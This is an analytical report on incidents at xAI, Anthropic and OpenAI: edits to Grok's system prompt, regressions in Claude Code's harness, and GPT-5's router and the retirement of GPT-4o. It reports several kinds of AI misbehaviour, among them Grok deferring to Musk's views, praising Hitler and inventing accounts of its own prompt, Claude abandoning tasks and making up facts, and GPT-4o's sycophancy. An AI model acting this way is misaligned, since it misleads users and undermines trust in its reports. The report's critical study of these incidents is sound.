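About a week after Grok 3's release, users noticed a new instruction: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits screenshots of the instruction to an X user called Wyatt Walls. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a report that it also appeared in Grok's displayed reasoning. The instruction did not fully work, since Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X.

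xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, confirmed the edit. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as blaming an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said that Musk had played no part and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. The wording of the instruction is therefore well established, because the outside evidence and the company agree. For the employee's role and Musk's lack of involvement, there is only Babuschkin's word.

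It's also unclear how the edit got through. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that reviewers missed it before a larger update went live, which is hard to reconcile with the employee having consulted nobody. Perhaps the employee asked no one about that line and the reviewers later overlooked it among many other changes. If so, xAI needed better reviews as well as tighter access controls.

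Babuschkin argued that the system was "working as it should" because users could see the prompt. But the prompt instructed Grok never to display it, which Babuschkin said was only to keep it from appearing in answers by accident.

Critics also doubt that the removal solved the problem. By April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI used other controls, such as further training. That's plausible, but a change in the search results Grok relied on could also have softened its answers.

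### May: "white genocide" in answers about baseball

On 14 May, people who asked Grok about a baseball player's salary or HBO's name changes got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right claim that journalists and courts have widely disputed. Grok sometimes apologized for going off topic, then brought up South Africa again. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

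xAI explained itself late on Thursday. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces its statement, which put an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May. The edit had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and whoever made it had circumvented xAI's review process for prompts. The company named nobody and did not publish the words. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that xAI did not explain how an unauthorized person could have such access, or why nobody noticed at first.

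There is no doubt that Grok kept talking about "white genocide". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Aric Toler of the New York Times documented the behavior and CNBC reproduced it. xAI says a prompt edit was the cause. Outside experts had already guessed this, and a fault that appears and vanishes within hours fits a prompt edit much better than retraining.

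The dispute is mostly about who made the edit. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, noted that this was the second time a lone actor had been blamed. Critics also pointed out that Musk often shares claims about the persecution of white South Africans. That is weak evidence against any particular person, since the edit could have come from Musk, from an employee hoping to please him, or from one hoping to embarrass him.

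Many people tried to settle the question by asking Grok. In some replies Grok wrote that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real, but in a reply to CNBC it wrote that it had not been programmed to promote the idea. It also gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci the purported text of the edit. After xAI issued its statement, Grok wrote that "some rogue employee" was responsible, which xAI had implied but not stated.

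Grok's own statements about its prompt and how it was changed are not reliable evidence. A model can sometimes copy out its prompt accurately, because the text is in its context window, but it can also invent a plausible one. It has no record of who edited the prompt or why. Grok can also draw on posts on X, so its explanation may simply repeat what users or xAI have written there. Grok's displayed reasoning quoted the February instruction correctly, but the quotation became solid evidence only when Babuschkin confirmed it.

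The effects of an edit can be hard to trace. On 15 May Grok questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, suggesting that the number might have been manipulated for political reasons. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company attributed this to the same edit. But according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI had not clarified as of 19 May whether the two were connected. The text that Grok gave Tufekci reportedly called for skepticism of mainstream narratives, which would explain the answer if the text was real. However, the South Africa replies had stopped the day before, so the edit could have caused the answer only if at least part of it was still in place.

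### July: old instructions return

xAI changed Grok's public prompt over the weekend of 4 July. The new version told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", Fortune (2025) reported, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On Tuesday 8 July Grok praised Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Later that week xAI apologized and instead blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. The update had unexpectedly added old instructions to the prompt at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. Staff saw bad replies the next morning and disabled the bot at 3:13 PM, about 16 hours after the update.

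To find the harmful lines, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether Grok's behavior changed. It blamed three lines, which instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that together they led Grok to copy the hatred already in a thread. This partly reconciles xAI's account with Musk's, because the instructions had made Grok too compliant.

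Each line might look harmless to a reviewer. Some may have been in ordinary use before. Fortune describes a prompt from about two months earlier that warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and the revived lines included a nearly identical warning. Grok did not call itself MechaHitler in May, so the old lines may have been safer with the rest of the old prompt than with the new one, though the model could also have changed in the meantime.

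The main problem with xAI's explanation is the timing. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, an opinion column, quotes a thread from the weekend before the faulty update, in which Grok agreed that a particular group was injecting subversive themes into Hollywood films and named Jewish executives. If xAI's dates are right, the old instructions can't have caused that reply. NBC News found that Grok had earlier criticized "antisemitic myths" about Hollywood, but the two replies could differ by chance.

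The weekend's public edit seems the obvious cause of the failure. xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims on Tuesday night, The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reports, but the company's published account of the failure did not blame that line. Within days, a revised prompt again encouraged such claims, this time if they had "empirical evidence" behind them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

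Most likely, the weekend edit made Grok somewhat worse and Monday night's update made it much worse. xAI could have checked this by running the same threads with neither change, with each one alone and with both. In its statement, xAI doesn't mention testing the weekend edit. It does say that no other service using a Grok model was affected, which supports its claim that the weights were not at fault.

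### Grok 4 and later incidents

Grok 4, released the same week, had two problems that no one had written into its prompt. One was that it often searched X for Musk's posts first when users asked for its opinion on a sensitive subject. When asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched for what Musk had written about Israel, Gaza and Hamas. When asked whom "one" should support, it drew on a wider range of sources, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked for the company's or Musk's position.

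The other problem came from the July failure, because deleting the old instructions had not removed what people had written about them. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found a viral meme about MechaHitler and answered "Hitler".

xAI fixed both through the prompt on 15 July. Willison (2025) found the changes on GitHub, where xAI now published its prompts. One new line required Grok's answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that line, so the first wording had probably left a gap. The company acknowledged in the prompt itself that a fix to the underlying model was still in the works.

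Later Grok incidents reported through August 2026 don't clearly involve edited instructions. StartupCafe's *Platforma X (Twitter) investighează postări rasiste şi ofensatoare generate de inteligența artificială* reports that in March 2026 X investigated racist posts Grok had written at users' request. IBTimes UK (2026) describes offensive posts that outsiders provoked by exploiting a loophole. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes gibberish responses in August to a technical glitch, a term broad enough to cover almost any cause.

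### Whether xAI's remedies would have stopped the next case

In February, xAI responded mainly by undoing the bad change. In May, it promised reviews that employees could not bypass, to block bad changes, and a 24-hour monitoring team to detect them. After July, it deleted the old instructions, rewrote the surrounding system and added more tests and monitoring.

| Remedy | Kind of control | Effect on the next case |
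|---|---|---|
| Removing the line about Musk and Trump (February) | Corrective | None in May, because someone could still edit the prompt without approval |
| Review that employees can't bypass (May) | Preventive | Little in July, unless reviewers saw the finished prompt as well as the code |
| Monitoring around the clock (May) | Detective | Could have shortened the July failure but not prevented it |
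| Deleting the old instructions (July) | Corrective | None on Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, which had another cause |
| More tests before release (July) | Preventive | Might have caught those searches, if testers had asked Grok for its opinions |

xAI had eight weeks to carry out its May promises before the July failure. Nothing suggests that anyone bypassed review on 7 July. The update changed code, and reviewers usually see only the lines that change. If one of those lines activated old instructions stored elsewhere, a reviewer could have approved it without seeing them. Showing reviewers the complete prompt before and after the change would prevent this.

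Monitoring did not work well either. The update went live at 11 PM, and staff noticed bad replies the next morning, up to 13 hours later. At least three more hours passed before they disabled the bot. A round-the-clock team is meant to catch problems overnight, though perhaps few people triggered the fault then. xAI did not explain whether the team was in place or what it saw.

xAI also says that it already tested Grok before releases. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page with a copy of the July statement, includes a passage on these checks, which covered the prompt and a range of typical X users. The statement doesn't make clear whether xAI ran them on the 7 July update. Teams often reserve such tests for new models and deliberate prompt edits, and this update was neither.

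The number of tests needed to catch a fault depends on how often it appears. If the May edit had affected only one reply in ten, 50 ordinary questions would have revealed it more than 99% of the time. If the July instructions caused hateful replies to one post in 1,000, the same 50 questions would have caught the problem about 5% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would have required roughly 3,000 questions. Testing with posts chosen for their hostility would take far fewer attempts. xAI replayed the threads that had caused trouble, but only after the failure.

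### Change control for prompts

Software companies have standard ways to keep one person from altering an important system, and they can apply the same methods to prompts. One is two-person approval, in which someone other than the author must accept each edit. The servers need to enforce this rule by refusing any prompt that a second person hasn't approved, because a written policy alone depends on everyone following it. Enforced approval would probably have stopped the May edit, unless the second person agreed with it or approved it without reading it.

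Access limits reduce the number of people who can change the live prompt. Most staff can propose edits, but only a few accounts, or only an automated release system, can deploy them. Companies usually keep an emergency route for urgent fixes. To keep it from becoming routine, they can have the system alert other staff immediately when someone uses it and require a review afterward.

An audit log records who changed what and when, and the people making the changes can't alter it. It doesn't prevent bad edits, but it makes faults quicker to trace and secret edits riskier for whoever makes them. xAI evidently had some record, since it could time the May edit to within minutes. Outsiders can't see such a log, so they still don't know who made the edit or what it contained. DiResta proposed that companies publish versioned prompts, disclose manual changes to a model's behavior, and keep audit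 trails of its outputs. An audit trail of outputs would have helped in May, when someone deleted many of the replies.

These methods protect a company from its staff but do much less to protect users from a change that the company's owner wants. WUSF (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization and got the answer "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns. A change like that could pass a two-person review and appear correctly in the log. xAI's promises in May covered only edits that employees made without review.

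## Changes to settings, memory and prompts in Claude Code in spring 2026

In spring 2026, three changes by Anthropic made Claude Code, its programming harness, perform worse, although Claude's weights and the API stayed the same. The changes also reached Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, and the company's toolkit for building agents.

Anthropic described the changes in a postmortem on 23 April. They started and ended on different dates and affected different requests, so together they looked like one broad, erratic decline.

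### Less thinking by default

When Anthropic added Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. The model occasionally thought so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, describing it as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" in the release note, which is copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*.

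More thinking usually improves a model's work, because the model can plan, check its guesses and drop bad ideas before editing any code. But thinking takes time and counts toward a subscriber's usage limit. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort on most tasks. A small average loss can still affect some people badly. If nine tasks in ten are easy and unaffected, and success on the hard ones falls from 60% to 40%, the overall success rate drops by only two percentage points, but a developer who uses Claude only for hard tasks gets a third fewer successes.

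Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, wrote in a thread copied in Hacker News' *Issue* that Anthropic tries not to change settings on users' behalf but thought this one important. After complaints, Anthropic added a startup notice and an easier way to choose the effort level, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic doesn't say why, but it isn't surprising, because the company had told users that medium suited most tasks, and someone who gets a mediocre answer can't see the better one that high effort might have produced.

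The reversal that the postmortem dates to 7 April covered only Team and Enterprise customers and people paying through the API or a cloud service, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). Individual subscribers using Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 stayed on medium until the week of 20 April, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026*. People on the Max plan were therefore exposed for about seven weeks, not five. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* lists their change, one version after the one in which Anthropic says it had resolved all three problems.

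### Reasoning that vanished at every turn

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper to return to an old session. Claude Code resends the whole conversation with every request. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes how the company's servers store their calculations and reuse them as long as the start of the request is unchanged. The cache expires when it goes unused, so after an hour's break the servers would have to process the whole conversation again anyway. Anthropic therefore decided to shorten the conversation at that point by dropping old reasoning.

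The harness did this with every later request instead of once, telling the API each time to keep only the latest block of reasoning. The table shows an invented session in which a developer builds an online shop, with one block of reasoning per turn.

| Turn | Developer's request | Reasoning behind Claude's edit | Earlier reasoning Claude could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop charging tax twice | A: keep the old tax function, because refunds use it | None |
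| 2 | Fix the failing test | B: the test expects the old total, so correct the test | A |
| | *The developer leaves for 90 minutes* | | |
| 3 | Add discount codes | C: subtract the discount before tax, because the shop's rules require it | B |
| 4 | Show the discount on receipts | D: round only the final total, so that receipts add up | C |
| 5 | Simplify the price code | | D |

At turn 5 Claude can still see that it subtracted the discount before tax, but not why. If the harness had worked as planned, C would still have been there. Without it, Claude may move the calculation because the code looks neater that way, or it may reread the shop's rules and repeat its earlier work. Users reported this kind of forgetfulness and repetition, along with odd choices of tools. A message sent while Claude was using a tool also counted as a new turn, so Claude could lose its reasons for the task it was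 still doing.

The bug also made sessions more expensive. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that removing a block of reasoning invalidates the cache from that point on, so the servers must process everything after it again. At the API prices quoted by one heavy user, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price, and writing one to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price.

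Suppose a conversation is 100,000 tokens long and the next message adds 2,000. With the cache intact, the request costs as much as 12,500 ordinary input tokens. If the harness removes a block of reasoning 40,000 tokens from the end, only the first 60,000 tokens can come from the cache, and the cost rises to that of 58,500 ordinary tokens, nearly five times as much. Subscription limits may not follow API prices exactly, but Anthropic believes these cache misses caused the separate complaints about limits running out too fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

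### A limit of 25 words

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write at length. According to Anthropic, this makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. At launch, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wrote the instruction with Opus 4.7 in mind but also applied it to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

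Anthropic doesn't explain how a word limit led to worse code. Between tool calls, an agent often writes down what it has found and what it plans to do, and later steps draw on those notes. A 25-word limit may leave no room for details that those steps need.

The line had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage only during its investigation, when it used a broader set of evaluations and ran ablations, as xAI had on Grok's prompt. It removed one line at a time and reran the tests. For example, if Claude passes 70% of coding tasks both with the full prompt and without the first line, but 73% without the second, the second line is probably hurting performance. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

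At a pass rate of about 70%, two independent runs would need roughly 1,900 tasks each for a three-point difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or name the evaluation. Running many evaluations also makes a chance drop in one of them more likely, though the same drop in two models makes that explanation less convincing.

Testing one line at a time can also miss problems that several lines cause together. If two lines both call for brevity, removing either changes little because the other still applies. This is relevant because Anthropic says the limit hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Testing every pair would solve this, but a prompt with 100 lines has 4,950 pairs.

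### What one developer's logs recorded

By the time of the postmortem, users had been complaining for weeks. The best-known complaint was a GitHub issue. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo, who holds that position. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she wrote that Claude could not be trusted with complex engineering and that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

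Claude wrote *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a report posted by benvanik (2026), from a single developer's logs. The logs cover 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls in four projects between 30 January and 1 April. TechRadar gives the same figures but describes the evidence as the company's analysis.

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
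|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

All four measures got worse, which is consistent with a model acting before gathering enough context. The report also estimates how much Claude was thinking from the length of the signature attached to each block of reasoning, which correlates closely with the length of the reasoning itself (0.971 over 7,146 samples). By this estimate, the median reasoning length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of the month.

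The causes are less clear. The report gives the cause as a rollout in early March that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that this only changed the display, and that the missing text had probably misled the analysis. But the drop in February came while the reasoning was still visible, so his objection can't explain it. For that drop, he pointed to adaptive thinking, a feature that arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to think. The comparison therefore spans the launch of a new model as well as changes to the harness.

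After a good February, the developer also went from running at most three simultaneous sessions to ten or more, across more projects. The most quoted figure is the 173 times a script detected Claude giving up early or dodging responsibility between 8 and 25 March, compared with none before. It is also the weakest figure, because he wrote the script in response to that behavior.

The report's claim that API requests rose 80-fold from February to March is also doubtful. Its other figures imply about 16,000 tool calls in the two weeks ending 12 February, yet it lists only 1,498 requests for all of February, so the records for that month are probably incomplete.

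### Complaints that were right but only partly explained

Some users left, including a Hacker News commenter who had paid $200 a month since June 2025 and canceled to try OpenAI's Codex. Another commenter had complained on Reddit for days and been mocked or told that their own usage was the problem. Several people in the same thread had noticed nothing wrong, and some thought this was because they gave Claude small, well-defined tasks. One developer found twice as many expletives per message in the latest week of logs, but acknowledged that either the model or their own patience could have degraded.

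Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that users felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong. The postmortem confirmed that something had been wrong, and Willison concluded that the complaints were based on real problems.

The postmortem explains well the shallow work at the default setting from 4 March and the forgetfulness from 26 March, and it probably explains why usage limits drained quickly. It can't explain the decline in February, which came before any of the three changes, or similar trouble reported by people who used Claude through other companies' tools, outside Anthropic's harness. Some of these people disliked Opus 4.6 itself and went back to Opus 4.5, so part of the decline may have come from the new model. InfoQ (2026) also reports a Reddit complaint, which the postmortem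 doesn't address, that Claude Code was handing more work to Haiku, a cheaper model.

The postmortem's most serious omission is that it doesn't mention adaptive thinking. The developer behind the logs said he had set effort to the maximum and turned adaptive thinking off, so neither setting explains his results. But about two weeks before the postmortem, Cherny, writing as bcherny, reported on another user's sessions, all at high effort. He said that Claude had produced no reasoning at all in the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning and said his team was investigating. Turning it off helped some users and not others.

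The size of the decline is also uncertain. Nolan cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, who said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but gives no sample or method to compare with Anthropic's 3%. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. Older Claude models did so in 50% and 51%, so the tests suggest a long-standing weakness more than a recent decline.

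Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had strained its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. All three changes would also have reduced the load on its servers if they had gone as planned. But this doesn't amount to secret throttling, since Anthropic announced the first change and the bug in the second increased the load. The logs don't clearly show rationing by load either. After 8 March, Claude's estimated thinking was 17.7% lower outside working hours than during them, although the off-peak period included the busy early evening. The report cited the large hourly swings as a sign of rationing, but its most extreme hour contained only 13 samples.

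## The GPT-5 launch, its broken router and the removal of older models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the router that chose between its models broke for part of the day. OpenAI also deliberately removed most users' access to older models without notice, misjudging how people would react.

### What the router did

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT's paying users picked from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Most stayed with the default. Altman said that before the launch, only 7% of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan and under 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day. Willison (2025) saw this as a sign that few people had ever switched away from GPT-4o.

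OpenAI built the router to choose for users between a fast model and a reasoning model, based on signals such as a request's complexity. A request to reword an email would normally go to the fast model, and a request to find the error in a long proof to the reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI trained the router on when users manually switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. It did not disclose the router's design, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes, so outsiders can't tell how the router weighed these signals.

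OpenAI's launch post also reported benchmark scores at high reasoning effort, which OpenAI described in a footnote as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Even when the router worked, users whose questions went to the fast model did not get the performance shown in the charts.

### How a broken router lowers quality

In a hypothetical example, ChatGPT receives 800 easy requests and 200 hard ones. The fast model answers 95% of the easy requests correctly but only 50% of the hard ones. The reasoning model answers 80% of the hard ones correctly. A working router sends all the easy requests to the fast model and 180 of the hard ones to the reasoning model. When the router fails, every request goes to the fast model.

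| | Correct on easy requests | Correct on hard requests | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router working | 95% | 77% | 91.4% |
| Everything sent to the fast model | 95% | 50% | 86.0% |

The overall success rate drops by 5.4 percentage points, which is the share of requests that are hard (0.2) times the share of those that the router normally identifies (0.9) times the gap between the two models (0.3). The drop is 27 points for people who ask only hard questions, and people who ask only easy ones notice nothing. Offline evaluations of the two models would show no change, because neither model has changed.

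The real gap depends on the task. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark designed to provoke made-up claims in multi-turn conversations, measured a hallucination rate of 71.8% for GPT-5 and 64.8% for GPT-5 with thinking. On coding questions, the rates were 50.3% and 41.2%. Losing the reasoning model would have made answers worse on these tasks, but by much less than in the example. Both versions failed so often that a user could hardly tell from one wrong answer which model had written it.

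### What failed and what OpenAI changed

On 8 August Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had broken the day before and was "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". His post, which Willison reproduces, is the main evidence for the fault. TechRadar's *'We hear you'* reports that on Reddit he called it a "sev", engineers' shorthand for a serious incident. Altman did not give the cause, the exact times or the share of requests affected. He also didn't say where the requests went, though sending too many to the fast model would best explain why GPT-5 seemed dumber.

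In the same post, Altman said OpenAI was adjusting the "decision boundary", the level of difficulty at which the router sends a request to the reasoning model. Lowering it sends more hard requests to that model, but also more easy ones that a faster, less expensive model could handle. The adjustment was separate from the outage, and it suggests that the router had been choosing the wrong model too often even when it worked.

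OpenAI then gave users more control. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025) reports that GPT-5 Thinking was in the main model menu by 9 August. By 12 August, users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and Altman had promised a display showing which model was answering. Plus subscribers could at first send GPT-5 Thinking 200 messages a week, not counting those the router sent there. OpenAI raised the limit to 3,000, and a smaller model answered once users reached it.

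The low initial limit encouraged suspicion, also reported by The Decoder, that OpenAI was using the router to steer people toward cheaper models. On 10 August, Altman promised that all limits would "shortly be higher than they were before gpt-5", as quoted by LatestLY, which implies that some were still lower. But the share of free users who used reasoning each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. This counts against OpenAI simply cutting back on reasoning, but it doesn't rule out rationing for the heaviest users, because the figures count people, not requests.

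Automatic routing probably helped people who had never used the model menu and frustrated those who had used it to pick models well. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thezvi called Auto, the routed option, a poor product for paying users and thought they still had to pick the right model every time.

### Models that disappeared overnight

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as soon as it reached a user's account. Willison noted that there was "no deprecation period at all". Old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5, and those with o3 opened in GPT-5 Thinking. Only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could still choose GPT-4o, according to 9to5Mac (2025).

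A better model can ruin a workflow because people adapt their prompts to the old model's habits. For example, a writer who has learned to tell a wordy model to be brief may get answers that are too short from a model that is already brief. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes someone who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and described losing it without notice as "a huge blow".

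Other users felt the loss of GPT-4o personally. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. Another user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Rui's history was still available in the old conversations, but a different model now generated his replies.

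On 8 August, a day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. On 12 August he said it was in the menu for all paying users, and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model again. Free users did not get it back.

### Who protested, and why

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 381 accounts on X, all published between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. More than half the posts fit none of the study's ten codes.

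Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a protest about rights. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights 27.7% of the time, compared with 14.9% for other posts. The rate was 51.6% among posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these. The two measures also overlap in meaning, since people who complain that a company took away their choice are likely to talk about rights. Still, mentioning a loss of choice had no clear connection with expressions of grief or betrayal, so the complaint about choice seems at least partly separate from the complaint about losing a companion.

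Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and gathered 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's manner or the quality of its replies, 29% user rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Each post could count toward at most two reasons. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts, and almost a quarter of those it could interpret fit none of the study's themes, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

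Both studies sampled people who had joined a campaign, so neither shows how the average ChatGPT user felt. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost capability. That fits many of the posts, but the people who described broken workflows had a practical complaint, even if GPT-5 was the stronger model by most measures.

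### Sensitive conversations sent to another model

After GPT-4o returned, people who chose it could still be switched to another model. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI said it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models partway through a chat when "sensitive and emotional topics" came up.

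OpenAI did this because GPT-4o had a record of flattery and some people had gone through mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. But people who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could now lose it in the conversations they wanted it for. About 8% of the posts Wu analyzed were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other interventions that changed how the model behaved.

A safety router also makes mistakes, and because most messages aren't sensitive, even a low error rate can affect many ordinary ones. Suppose 100 messages in 10,000 need special care, and the router catches 90 of them but wrongly switches 2% of the rest. It then switches 198 ordinary messages, more than twice the number of sensitive ones it catches. OpenAI might accept those errors if missing a person in crisis is far worse than annoying someone writing a sad story. The actual error rates would help show whether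 that was reasonable, but neither statement Wu quotes includes them.

OpenAI later cut back the routing meant to match questions with models, for both free and paying users, but kept automatic switching for safety and at usage limits. In March 2026, it made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for subscribers who had used up their GPT-5.4 Thinking allowance, but did not list it in their model menu.

### GPT-4o's final removal

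On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2. It also said that requests from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the models were.

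The 0.1% figure represents 100,000 people choosing GPT-4o that day for every 100 million using ChatGPT. It may also understate the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because only paying users had the menu. If OpenAI counted all users and one in 20 paid, the figure would be 2% of those with the option, a small but not negligible minority.

Fifteen days was also short for "plenty of notice". OpenAI had announced GPT-5's retirement three months ahead, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), so GPT-4o's users, the most devoted of any model's, got much less warning than GPT-5's. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o on 17 February, so users lost one way around the retirement. Posting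 under #keep4o peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than in August.

OpenAI has since retired models routinely. It withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its launch, and scheduled GPT-5.5's retirement for 14 October 2026. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets such customers keep selected older models for a limited period while they adapt.

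### Should a company keep old models available?

The simplest argument for retiring older models is the cost of keeping them available. Each model needs chips that keep its weights loaded, and those chips are underused when the model has few users. Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again* reports that in August 2025 Altman limited GPT-4.5 to the Pro plan because it "costs a lot of GPUs". Older models also take up staff time, and OpenAI said that retiring them let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

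The safety argument is more contested. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. OpenAI also said GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. An OpenAI technical staff member who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, though he was not speaking for the company.

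However, OpenAI cited low usage and better replacements when it announced GPT-4o's retirement, and did not say the model was unsafe. It had also kept offering GPT-4o to paying customers for six months after restoring it. That was a long time if OpenAI considered the model dangerous for vulnerable people, even with sensitive conversations going to other models.

Many in the #keep4o campaign took users' distress as evidence that GPT-4o was valuable and that OpenAI should have asked before removing it. A researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* saw the attachment as a danger, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its removal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) similarly argues that a model's behavior is best controlled before attachment to it becomes widespread. Distress alone can't show which view is right, since people may grieve for something that helped them or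 something that harmed them. Following the same users before and after the change would be more informative than studying public posts.

The strongest argument for continuity supports an orderly ending rather than permanent access. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Longer notice would have used some of OpenAI's computing power for a few more months, but it would have given people time to rebuild their workflows or say goodbye. Getting the successor's warmth right is harder. Altman wanted GPT-5 to be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", and users then complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar.

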